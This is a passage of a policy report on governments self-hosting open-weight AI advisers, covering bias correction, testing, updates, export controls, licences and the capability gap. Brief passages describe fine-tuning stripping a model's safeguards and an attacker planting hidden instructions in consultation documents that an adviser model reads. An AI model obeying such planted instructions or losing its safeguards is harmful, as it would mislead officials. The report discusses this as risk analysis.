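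When a ministry fine-tunes a model to correct a slant, the model will also generalise from whatever the training examples have in common, even though none are malicious. Suppose staff want to end the model's leniency towards its developer, and every example they write recommends a harsh penalty for the developer. The model might learn to be harsh towards all companies, or to ignore evidence in a company's favour. Including cases where the developer did nothing wrong would make either outcome less likely.

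Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that models became more willing to help with harmful requests after training on ordinary, harmless examples. Restrictions can also be removed deliberately, and Albergotti points out that if censorship is easy to strip out, other restrictions are too. An in-house adviser with weakened safeguards might help a disgruntled official with something it would previously have refused. Tests after a correction should therefore cover safety and general competence as well as the slant.

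### Whether a slant is gone or only quiet

A model fine-tuned to correct a bias between two countries or companies may have learned to treat them evenly, or only to give good answers to questions that resemble its training examples. Testing it on those examples cannot show which it has learned. Staff need to test it on questions that differ from the training data in several ways, and to put the same questions to the original model for comparison.

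The invented model from earlier was 2 points too lenient towards its developer on a 10-point scale. Staff fine-tune it in English, then run 50 pairs of questions of each kind and find the following average differences in the developer's favour.

| Questions | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the training examples | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Topics left out of the training | 2.1 | 1.2 |
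| Trained topics, asked in French | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Indirect tasks, such as drafting a budget | 1.8 | 1.6 |

If the differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of each average is 3/√50, or about 0.42, so an average within roughly 0.8 points of zero could be due to chance. The correction worked on the trained topics, but a substantial slant remains everywhere else, so staff who ran only the first test would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed.

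Staff can hold some topics out of training and test the model on them afterwards. They should also look for topics that nobody thought to list. Rager and colleagues built an automated search that uses each forbidden subject it finds to look for others. With it, they found that a Llama model DeepSeek had trained by distillation refused subjects such as Taiwan and human rights, although the original Llama answered questions about them. Naseh and colleagues, using a fixed list of questions, had found almost no evasions in DeepSeek's distilled models.

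Tests should cover the languages that officials use and those in which the slant was strongest, since R1 1776 did worse in Chinese. For an indirect test, staff could ask the model to list risks to the supply of computer chips and check whether the list includes a blockade of Taiwan, rather than ask whether Taiwan is a country.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original shows whether the training caused a change, and it can reveal overcorrection. A score of −1.5 in the table would mean the model had become unfair to the developer. Both models should run with the same prompts and compression. The comparison should also include subjects the training did not cover, because side effects are most likely to go unnoticed there.

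The scoring can also reintroduce a slant. Casademunt and colleagues drew their list of facts from an OpenAI model and had a Google model check it, which is reasonable for well-documented events but would be less so for a dispute over AI regulation. CTGT used judges from four companies and a sample of human scores, which is safer. Paired scores can miss omissions, so an official who knows the subject should also list the options before reading the model's list.

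## Keeping, updating and replacing the copy

Fine-tuning corrects only one set of weights, so the owner loses the correction when they replace those weights. The owner can delay this by keeping a frozen copy, a stored version of the weights that nobody changes. But every copy goes out of date, and the owner then needs a newer model from a developer who has no duty to provide one.

### What a frozen copy preserves

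If staff measure a model's slant in January, it will be the same in June as long as the weights and prompt haven't changed. The developer of a hosted model can change it after it has been tested, as OpenAI did with an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. That update would have invalidated any test a customer had run the week before.

A frozen copy also lets people re-examine advice after a decision. Suppose a minister raises fuel duty in March on the model's recommendation, and auditors review the decision in November. Staff can give the same weights the same question and documents, then add a critic's forecast that was missing from the database and see whether the recommendation changes. This works only if they also saved the system prompt, the retrieved passages, any correction file, the software version and the settings for how the model picks its words. The wording may still differ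 slightly, because a busy server processes questions in groups, which affects rounding in the calculations. Staff should therefore keep the original answer and repeat the question several times, which also shows how consistent the recommendation is.

### What it loses

The model has no information about events after its training data ends. A copy from early 2026 contains nothing about the American order that suspended Fable 5 that June, so a minister who asked whether any government had ever issued such an order might get the answer no.

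A frozen copy also keeps its faults, even if the developer fixes them in the next version. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a think tank's submission to the EU, quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can ensure "all existing copies receive safety updates". For an adviser, this matters most when outsiders write some of the documents it reads. An attacker can download the same weights, work out which hidden instructions the model obeys, and put them in a consultation response.

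Other people's advisers improve while an organisation keeps the same model. A trade ministry that kept its model for three years might negotiate against officials whose adviser was much better at finding weaknesses in a draft treaty.

Retrieval makes up for some of this. If staff keep the document collection current, an old model can quote this week's fuel prices and last month's court judgments. However, the software only finds passages that resemble the query. A new judgment on road pricing might destroy the case for raising fuel duty, but it could go unread if neither the minister's question nor the model's searches covered road pricing. A human expert who followed the news would bring it up. Retrieval also can't make a model better at reasoning, and any slant in the weights still affects how the model summarises the retrieved passages.

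### A controlled update

When a new version comes out, staff download it to a machine that officials don't use, check its hash, and read its licence, since the terms may have changed. They then ask both versions their stored test questions, using the same prompt, documents and compression.

Some answers will differ by chance, so staff first need to measure how often the old model's answers change between runs. Suppose they run it twice on 300 questions, and its main recommendation changes on 24 of them (8%). If the new model's main recommendation differs from the old model's on 66 (22%), the update has changed the recommendations considerably more than chance would explain.

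Officials then read the 66 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. At 15 minutes a pair, this takes about 16 hours, probably longer than the computers take to produce the answers. Many of the changes will be improvements, so officials should look for a pattern. Suppose 16 of the changed answers concern AI regulation or government purchases of AI, and 13 of those are more favourable to the new model's developer than the old answers were. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 13 or more would favour the developer only about 1% of the time. There might be an innocent explanation, such as newer facts that reflect well on the company, but staff should find it before they install the model.

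Next they redo the fine-tuning. The old correction file contains adjustments to the old weights, so it may not fit the new matrices, and if it does, its effect is unpredictable. They have to train a new correction from the original examples, which makes those examples more useful in the long run than the file. They then rerun all the tests, because the new version may respond differently to the same training.

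Finally, staff switch officials to the new version but keep the old one ready to run, with its own prompt, correction file and software. If the new adviser turns out badly, they can then go back by loading a different file. Staff should keep the test questions private, so that no developer can train on them, and add new ones as new disputes arise.

### How the developer's influence comes back

Self-hosting protects advice about disputes that begin after the download, but only until the next update. If a government taxes a foreign AI company in 2027 and installs the company's new model in 2028, the company has had a year to choose training texts and reward answers that present the tax as a mistake. It could do this without access to the government's computers.

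This influence is weaker than a hosted service's in some respects. The developer publishes the same weights for everyone, so it can't quietly give one ministry a different model, and anyone might discover the slant. The owner also decides when to update. Waiting three months lets outsiders test the new version first, and a ministry in a dispute with a developer can keep the older copy for questions about that dispute. A hidden behaviour that only the ministry's questions would trigger could still get past these defences.

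### Who decides whether there is a next version

Having a copy of one version doesn't entitle a user to the next. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues that countries using Chinese models depend on future releases rather than on the weights they already hold. She compares this with Huawei, whose power, in her view, came from being the telecoms equipment supplier that everyone had to return to. She considers the dependence shallow for now because a ministry can still switch to an American model. It would deepen if fine-tuned versions, software and trained engineers accumulated around one family of models faster than users could switch.

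Developers release weights while it suits them. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) quotes a product director at the Chinese company Z.ai who considered it "necessary to be open right now" to get people to use its models. Meta, whose Llama was the most common foundation for other countries' models, no longer releases its best models. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), Meta's AI chief confirmed that its Muse Spark model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", which allows for a later release. Internal reviews had found that, before safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. Chavez adds that Alibaba had also signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. The Atlantic Council observed in July 2026 that the strongest open-weight models had come from Chinese laboratories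 since 2025, so decisions in Beijing affect the supply more than any others.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The announcement (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The proposal therefore does not cover the DeepSeek and Qwen weights that governments already run.

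In an article by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the commerce ministry explained how the rules would treat AI models. Deploying a model on computers abroad would count as an export if the model contains restricted technology, but offering access to it as a service, through a website, an app or a connection to the customer's software, would not. Developers who release restricted technology as open source would get automatic licences, approved more or less on application. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. The outright prohibitions are narrower. They include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

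These priorities are the opposite of what a government that wants independence from developers would choose. The rules would not restrict hosted services, which give the developer the most control. But a Chinese company would need a licence to install an unpublished model in the government's data centre if the model contained restricted technology. Public releases could continue for as long as Beijing kept the licences for them automatic.

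One part has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register before transferring ownership of any listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, and this duty lasts until the revised list takes effect. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December.

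The draft is milder than some had feared. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, which predates the draft, did not expect Chinese open models to disappear but advised against taking every future release for granted. After the draft, a columnist argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was leaving the supply open while making clear that it could close it. That is probably right, and a government planning several years ahead should take the possibility of closure seriously.

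### The American debate

American officials have threatened Chinese developers more than they have acted against them. In July 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, were "on the table". Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list. The threat came with a White House official's accusation that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models on a large scale. By mid-October the government had added no company to the list in response to such accusations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has passed concerns the government's own purchases and systems, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. She doubts that a ban on downloads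 would be lawful.

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would leave foreign users' existing copies of Kimi running, but could make it harder for the company to train a successor. The administration was also reportedly considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That could stop a foreign customer from running Qwen on Amazon's computers, but not on their own servers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that could affect American models too. Officials with the power to block unsafe models might be especially cautious about open releases, since nobody can recall published weights.

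Others in Washington want more American open models. Congress advanced a bill in September to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that banning Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. A foreign government has little say in these decisions, though its choice of models depends on them.

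### National models built on foreign weights

A country with its own national model may still depend on a foreign developer. Chavez and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security counted 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed how they built their models, 23 (58%) relied at least partly on somebody else's open weights, including four that also trained from scratch. The other 17 trained only from scratch.

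Those 23 projects named 36 base models in total, because some used several. Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Qwen for five. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Taiwan's TAIDE all started from Llama, and the Emirati model K2-Think started from Qwen. Meta's decision about Muse Spark therefore affects governments that may never have dealt with Meta. Models built this way also keep their base model's slants unless further training removes them.

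A buyer may not be able to tell any of this from a model's name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a November report that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees want American firms to stop relying on Chinese models, but the warning applies equally to a Llama derivative in a European ministry. Before buying a model, a government should ask which base model and version it uses, and which models generated its training examples.

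### What a licence can take back

A developer can't delete a model that a user has downloaded, but the licence may let the developer end the user's right to use it. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, grants irrevocable copyright permission, so the developer can change the terms only for later versions. Meta's Llama licence is less secure because Meta may terminate it if the user breaches the terms, and the user must then delete the model.

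Some terms also apply to models that the user builds. Anyone who distributes a model made from a recent Llama version must put "Llama" at the start of its name and pass on the licence. Under Google's terms for Gemma 3, the model that checks Ukraine's permit applications, a model trained on Gemma's answers to imitate it counts as a derivative. If a government used Gemma to write its correction examples, Google's terms might therefore apply to the model trained on them, even if Google didn't make that model. Chavez found that national models built on open weights generally carry the licence of their base model.

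Licences are becoming stricter for large businesses. Moonshot requires large companies that host Kimi K3 to negotiate a separate agreement. A ministry that runs the model only for its own staff would probably not count as a hosting company, but a company that rents a hosted copy to a ministry might.

Licence terms are difficult to enforce. CFG cites the alleged military use of Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition. A developer would find it hard even to learn what a government was doing on an isolated server. Still, most governments don't want to break a contract, and a firm could face a lawsuit, so an irrevocable licence is worth having. Staff should store the licence text with the weights, because the version on the developer's website may change.

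### Preparing to change models

The House committees estimate that replacing models derived from Chinese ones can take months of work. They compare this to removing Huawei equipment, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme. The comparison exaggerates the physical difficulty, since replacing a model means changing files rather than equipment. The delay comes from finding where the model is used, rewriting prompts, redoing the fine-tuning and testing the result, much of which an owner can do in advance.

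| Remedy | Main cost | What it secures | What it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several base models | Testing and correcting each one | An alternative if one developer stops releasing or becomes hostile | A supply of new models if all of them stop |
| Stored reserve | Storage, plus occasional tests | A working adviser whatever happens to supply | Current knowledge or better abilities |
| Continued training | Computing, data and skilled staff | More recent knowledge, without a new release | The abilities of a newer generation |
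| Publicly funded model | Millions for computing alone, then more for each version | A successor that no foreign company can withhold | Quality, or neutrality towards whoever pays |
| Rehearsed switch | Staff time, perhaps a week or two a year | A short interruption | A good model to switch to |

Keeping models in storage as a reserve is by far the cheapest option. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on an ordinary drive. A government can download every promising release and decide later which to use, though it should check that its hardware can run them.

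Using several base models costs more but protects against more risks. Sharma describes how Southeast Asia's main regional models mix American and Chinese bases to avoid depending on either country. The bases should come from different jurisdictions, because a single export rule could stop two Chinese developers at once. Having the second model already running also helps. Uren recounts that when the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, the safeguards on leading commercial models hindered the analysis, so the company ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware instead.

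By the same calculation as for Apertus, continued training of a 70-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens of new laws, reports and news would take about 2,900 hours of processor time, or $6,000 to $9,000. The staff who prepare the texts and repair any damage to the model's behaviour would cost far more. Continued training could keep an adviser informed for a few years, but it would not make a 2026 model as capable as one from 2029.

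Of these remedies, only a publicly funded model can secure a successor, and only if the funding continues. CFG would have the EU direct some of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement to European open-weight developers, and prefers several suppliers to a single champion. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a larger alliance in which middle powers pool their purchasing power to support an alternative to the American and Chinese systems, which would work only if they agreed on common standards for buying AI. National projects could also supply one another, since 43 of the 50 that Chavez counted had released their weights in some form or planned to.

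To test the other preparations, staff could pretend once a year that the current model had become unusable and time how long it takes to get officials working with the reserve. If they have kept the training examples and test questions, loading the model and running the first tests might take a day, redoing the fine-tuning another day or two, and reading the changed answers two or three more. A ministry could reasonably aim for a week. A ministry that has never rehearsed should assume it would need months, as the committees estimated.

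## The cost in capability, and using open and closed models together

An organisation that hosts its own adviser can choose only among models whose weights it can get, and the best of these are less capable than the best closed models. Estimates of this capability lag ranged from about three to eight months in 2026. By accepting the lag, the organisation prevents the developer from influencing its adviser later. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the question, and an organisation that keeps both kinds of model can decide case by case.

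### How far open models trail

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch AI measured the time back to the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best open model available that day. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. The test was lenient, since an open model passed if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

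Open models were also 8 points behind on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI has separately found that the best models gain about 14 points a year, which makes 8 points nearly seven months of progress. A lag of four months is therefore at the optimistic end of Epoch AI's evidence.

CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Its method comes from the marking of exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model completes the task is

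1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek completes half the time.

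DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with models only two months older. Part of the discrepancy comes from the choice of tests. On three public mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. A ministry's questions are more like a private test, since nobody has published them with answers, so CAISI's less favourable figure may be the better guide. But CAISI tested only technical subjects and compared Chinese models with American ones rather than open with closed.

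*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares open and closed models only on cybersecurity, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks that take dozens of steps. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it. On the simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

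AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates the overall gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a more recent comparison, uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that refuses to use Chinese models may therefore face nearly twice the lag, at least if it wants an American one. The lag also grows between open releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by another 29 days because no better open model appeared.

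By coincidence, 3 December was also the date when open models were projected to catch up with closed ones. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, calculated that date in June by extending the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index, but did not take it very seriously because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

### What a lag in months says about advice

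These figures compare only public models. Closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap is therefore larger. This makes little difference to a ministry choosing an adviser, because it can't buy an unreleased model. It matters more when the ministry negotiates with the developer, whose own staff can use one.

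Tests can also overstate the practical gap between open and closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American closed models that had their safeguards switched off. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Ordinary customers get the American models with safeguards on, so the practical gap for cybersecurity work may be smaller.

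An average also hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of website design based on people's preferences, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Yet it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which some closed models got close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Open models seem particularly weak on unfamiliar tasks. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that no open model had matched OpenAI's o1-preview on a set of deliberately odd machine-learning problems, eleven months after its release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can track the gap over the years, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

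The closest benchmark to a test of advice is GDPval-AA, in which models do professional work such as writing reports. The original GDPval tasks, which OpenAI published in 2025, came from 44 occupations, including law and regulatory compliance. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a rating of 1,668 in July, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but 92 points below Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of that size means Fable 5 would produce the better work about 63% of the time. K3's predecessor from April scored 1,190. K3 also came second on the firm's private test of long office projects, so open models don't always do badly on questions their developers haven't seen.

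For some work, how well an adviser handles long documents will matter more than its general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares two models on finding several facts scattered through a million-token text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. A ministry that gave DeepSeek every response to a large consultation at once could expect it to miss a great deal. Staff could reduce this by splitting the responses into batches, though the model might then overlook connections between responses in different batches.

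The lag would not affect the result on many other jobs. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both manage tasks that would take a skilled person less than eight hours, and that neither can manage tasks that would take more than twelve. This estimate is generous, since it counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. The underlying tests mostly involve software, and Mozilla campaigns for open technology. Still, most questions that a minister asks an adviser would take an expert hours rather than days.

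These tests don't measure whether a recommendation worked out well, and a model can be excellent at mathematics and still have poor political judgment. A ministry can run its own rough check by collecting, say, 50 decisions from the past few months, giving both models only the documents officials had at the time, and asking experienced officials to rank the answers without knowing which model wrote which. The decisions should be more recent than either model's training data, which might otherwise include the outcomes. Where a model gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass by spring, staff can also compare it with what happened.

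### What it costs to run a large model

To answer at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the memory of the processors that run it. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, which need 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores some of the weights more precisely. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, points out that storing the weights at 8 bits would double the memory without improving K3's answers.

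K3 uses only about 103 billion weights for each token it generates, but the selection changes each time, so all its weights have to stay in memory, along with the data for each conversation. AMD (2026) describes running K3 on eight of its processors, each with 288 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). On each processor, the weights occupy 191 gibibytes and a single conversation of a million tokens needs another 14. That leaves about 83 gibibytes, enough for at most five more conversations of that length. Most conversations are far shorter and need much less memory.

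In October 2025, the American retailer Exxact listed a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors and 2.3 terabytes of processor memory, enough for K3, at $413,237. The price is probably higher now. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found these servers on sale there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, which implies an American price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports that Nvidia's biggest customers expect another increase early next year because memory has become more expensive. Electricity costs much less than the server. Exxact's server draws about 15.5 kilowatts, so running it at full power all year would cost about $20,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus cooling.

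A single server can run K3 for a small group of advisers but probably not for a whole ministry. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for regular service. That would take eight of Exxact's servers, or $3.3 million at the 2025 price. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that even Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3.

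Renting is no cheaper for constant use. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price of one B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, so renting eight around the clock would cost about $760,000 a year, more than the purchase price. The customer would also have to trust the company that owned the machines.

Many institutions spend much less and run much smaller models. TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop* describes a machine with 748 gigabytes of memory for about $91,100. That is barely enough memory to hold DeepSeek-R1 and too little for K3. Ticino's translation model has 8 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it needs 8 gigabytes and would fit on a good graphics card.

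The published lags are for the best open model, so they understate the lag for anyone who can't run it. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single processor 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within a year. A ministry with such hardware should plan for a lag of up to a year, rather than four months.

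### When independence is worth the lost accuracy

An invented example shows how a ministry could weigh lower ability against the risk of interference. Suppose the ministry asks yes-or-no questions in which the closed model's developer has a stake, such as whether a tax on AI services would drive investment abroad. The closed adviser is right 92% of the time if the developer leaves it alone and 50% of the time if the developer interferes. The self-hosted adviser is right 88% of the time in either case.

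If the probability of interference is q, the closed adviser's accuracy is

0.92 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q = 0.92 − 0.42q

This equals 0.88 when q is 0.04 / 0.42, or about 9.5%. The self-hosted adviser is the better choice if interference is more likely than that. But the self-hosted model may have inherited a slant on the same subject. If the slant reduces its accuracy to 80%, the threshold rises to 0.12 / 0.42, or about 29%.

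| Probability of interference | Accuracy of the closed adviser | Better choice if the open adviser is right 88% of the time | Better choice if the open adviser is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | Closed | Closed |
| 5% | 89.9% | Closed | Closed |
| 10% | 87.8% | Open | Closed |
| 20% | 83.6% | Open | Closed |
| 30% | 79.4% | Open | Open |

The threshold is the same if the open adviser is right 80% of the time for a different reason, such as a hardware budget that limits the ministry to a small model. The ministry can lower the threshold by buying a bigger server or by correcting a slant, and it can compare the cost of each.

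The closed model can also have an inherited slant, and one would expect it on questions about its developer. If that slant reduced its accuracy from 92% to 87%, the open adviser at 88% would be better even without any interference. Mistakes made under interference may also do more harm, because interference would push every answer towards the developer's interest, while ordinary mistakes fall in different directions. If they did twice as much harm as ordinary ones, the 9.5% threshold would fall to about 4.3%.

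Nobody has the data to calculate q for policy advice, but the ministry only has to judge whether q is above or below the threshold. For a question about school meals or bridge repairs, q is close to zero, so the closed adviser is the better choice because it is more accurate. For a dispute between the ministry and the developer, 10% would be a plausible guess.

### Dividing the questions

Since the answer differs from question to question, a ministry has good reason to keep both kinds of adviser and might divide its questions between them. Half of the software developers in Mozilla's survey already used both open and closed models, though probably more for cost and convenience than for independence.

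| Question | Adviser | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to regulate, tax or buy AI | Self-hosted | The closed model's developer has a stake |
| What to concede in a confidential negotiation | Self-hosted | A hosted service would receive the question |
| How a new flood barrier would affect insurance | Closed | The analysis is difficult and the developer has no obvious stake |
| Whether to summarise a report in one page or two | Self-hosted | Either model is good enough |
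| Whether to approve a large power station | Both, separately | The decision is important and the developer may want cheap electricity |

Besides laws about AI, a developer has interests in copyright, electricity prices, planning permission for data centres, competition policy and employment law. Its home government also has interests and can act through the developer, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. A ministry that sends its own model only the questions containing the word "AI" will therefore miss some of the riskier ones.

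The self-hosted model's developer also has interests. A Chinese model may be a reasonable adviser on a dispute with an American AI company but a poor one on a dispute with China. Ideally, a ministry would choose an open model whose developer has no stake in the matters on which the ministry distrusts the closed model. That may require two open models from different countries.

Staff can sometimes split a sensitive question so that the more capable closed model answers part of it. A ministry considering a tax on AI services could ask the closed model how firms responded to past taxes on banking or telecoms, then give the findings to its self-hosted model along with the actual proposal. The developer might still guess the purpose from a series of such questions, but would find it harder to slant the answers to its advantage.

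### What a second opinion adds

For an important decision, staff can ask both advisers and compare the answers. How much this helps depends on whether the advisers make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of questions. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

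where p is the error rate of each. With ρ at 0.6, that is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 6.4%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86.4% |
| One right and one wrong | 18% | 7.2% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6.4% |

On a yes-or-no question, the advisers agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong 1.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is wrong 6.9% of the time. That is not much better than asking one adviser, so a minister who took agreement as confirmation would be far too confident.

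A second opinion is more useful against interference, because a developer's tampering with its own service doesn't affect a copy of another company's model. In the earlier example, interference makes the closed adviser wrong half the time. If the open adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the interference, it still gets 88% of those questions right, so it contradicts most of the answers that interference made wrong.

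Staff could not tell from one disagreement that anything was wrong. If the two advisers made independent errors at rates of 8% and 12%, they would disagree on about 18% of questions without any interference, and on 50% under constant interference. A ministry that records disagreements by subject could therefore notice that its advisers disagree much more about AI regulation than about transport. An inherited slant in either model could cause the same pattern, so officials would still have to examine the answers to find out which adviser was at fault.

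The two advisers should answer separately, from the same documents. If staff show the closed model's answer to the open one and ask for comments, the open model will probably consider only the options in that answer. AI reviewers can also be too lenient towards models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. With separate answers, staff can also combine the two lists of options and ask why each adviser left out what the other included.

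### Why models from different developers make the same mistakes

Advisers bought from two different companies are not necessarily independent, because their models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would do so a third of the time. (The correlation of 0.6 in the example is a different measure, which concerns how often both models are wrong, whether or not they choose the same answer.) Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

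Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A ministry that chooses the strongest open model to reduce the capability lag may therefore be choosing the one most likely to repeat the closed model's mistakes.

Both studies relied largely on questions with a fixed answer, but open-ended questions show a similar pattern. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Two advisers that suggest the same few metaphors may also suggest the same few policies, and a minister who compared their lists would not find a policy that both had missed. All three studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and none tested policy advice, so the correlation between today's advisers could be higher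 or lower.

Models from different companies can share mistakes and omissions, partly because developers collect much of their pretraining text from the same public sources. If a mistaken claim about the effects of rent control appears on thousands of pages, models from several companies will learn it. None of them will learn to suggest an option that nobody has written about. Developers also train their models towards similar ideas of a good answer and evaluate them on many of the same benchmarks.

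Distillation links models more directly, because a new model trained on a rival's answers learns their mistakes along with their good reasoning, as Conmy's Llama model did from Qwen's. This can also happen unintentionally, because later models are pretrained on web data that now includes a great deal of text written by popular closed models.

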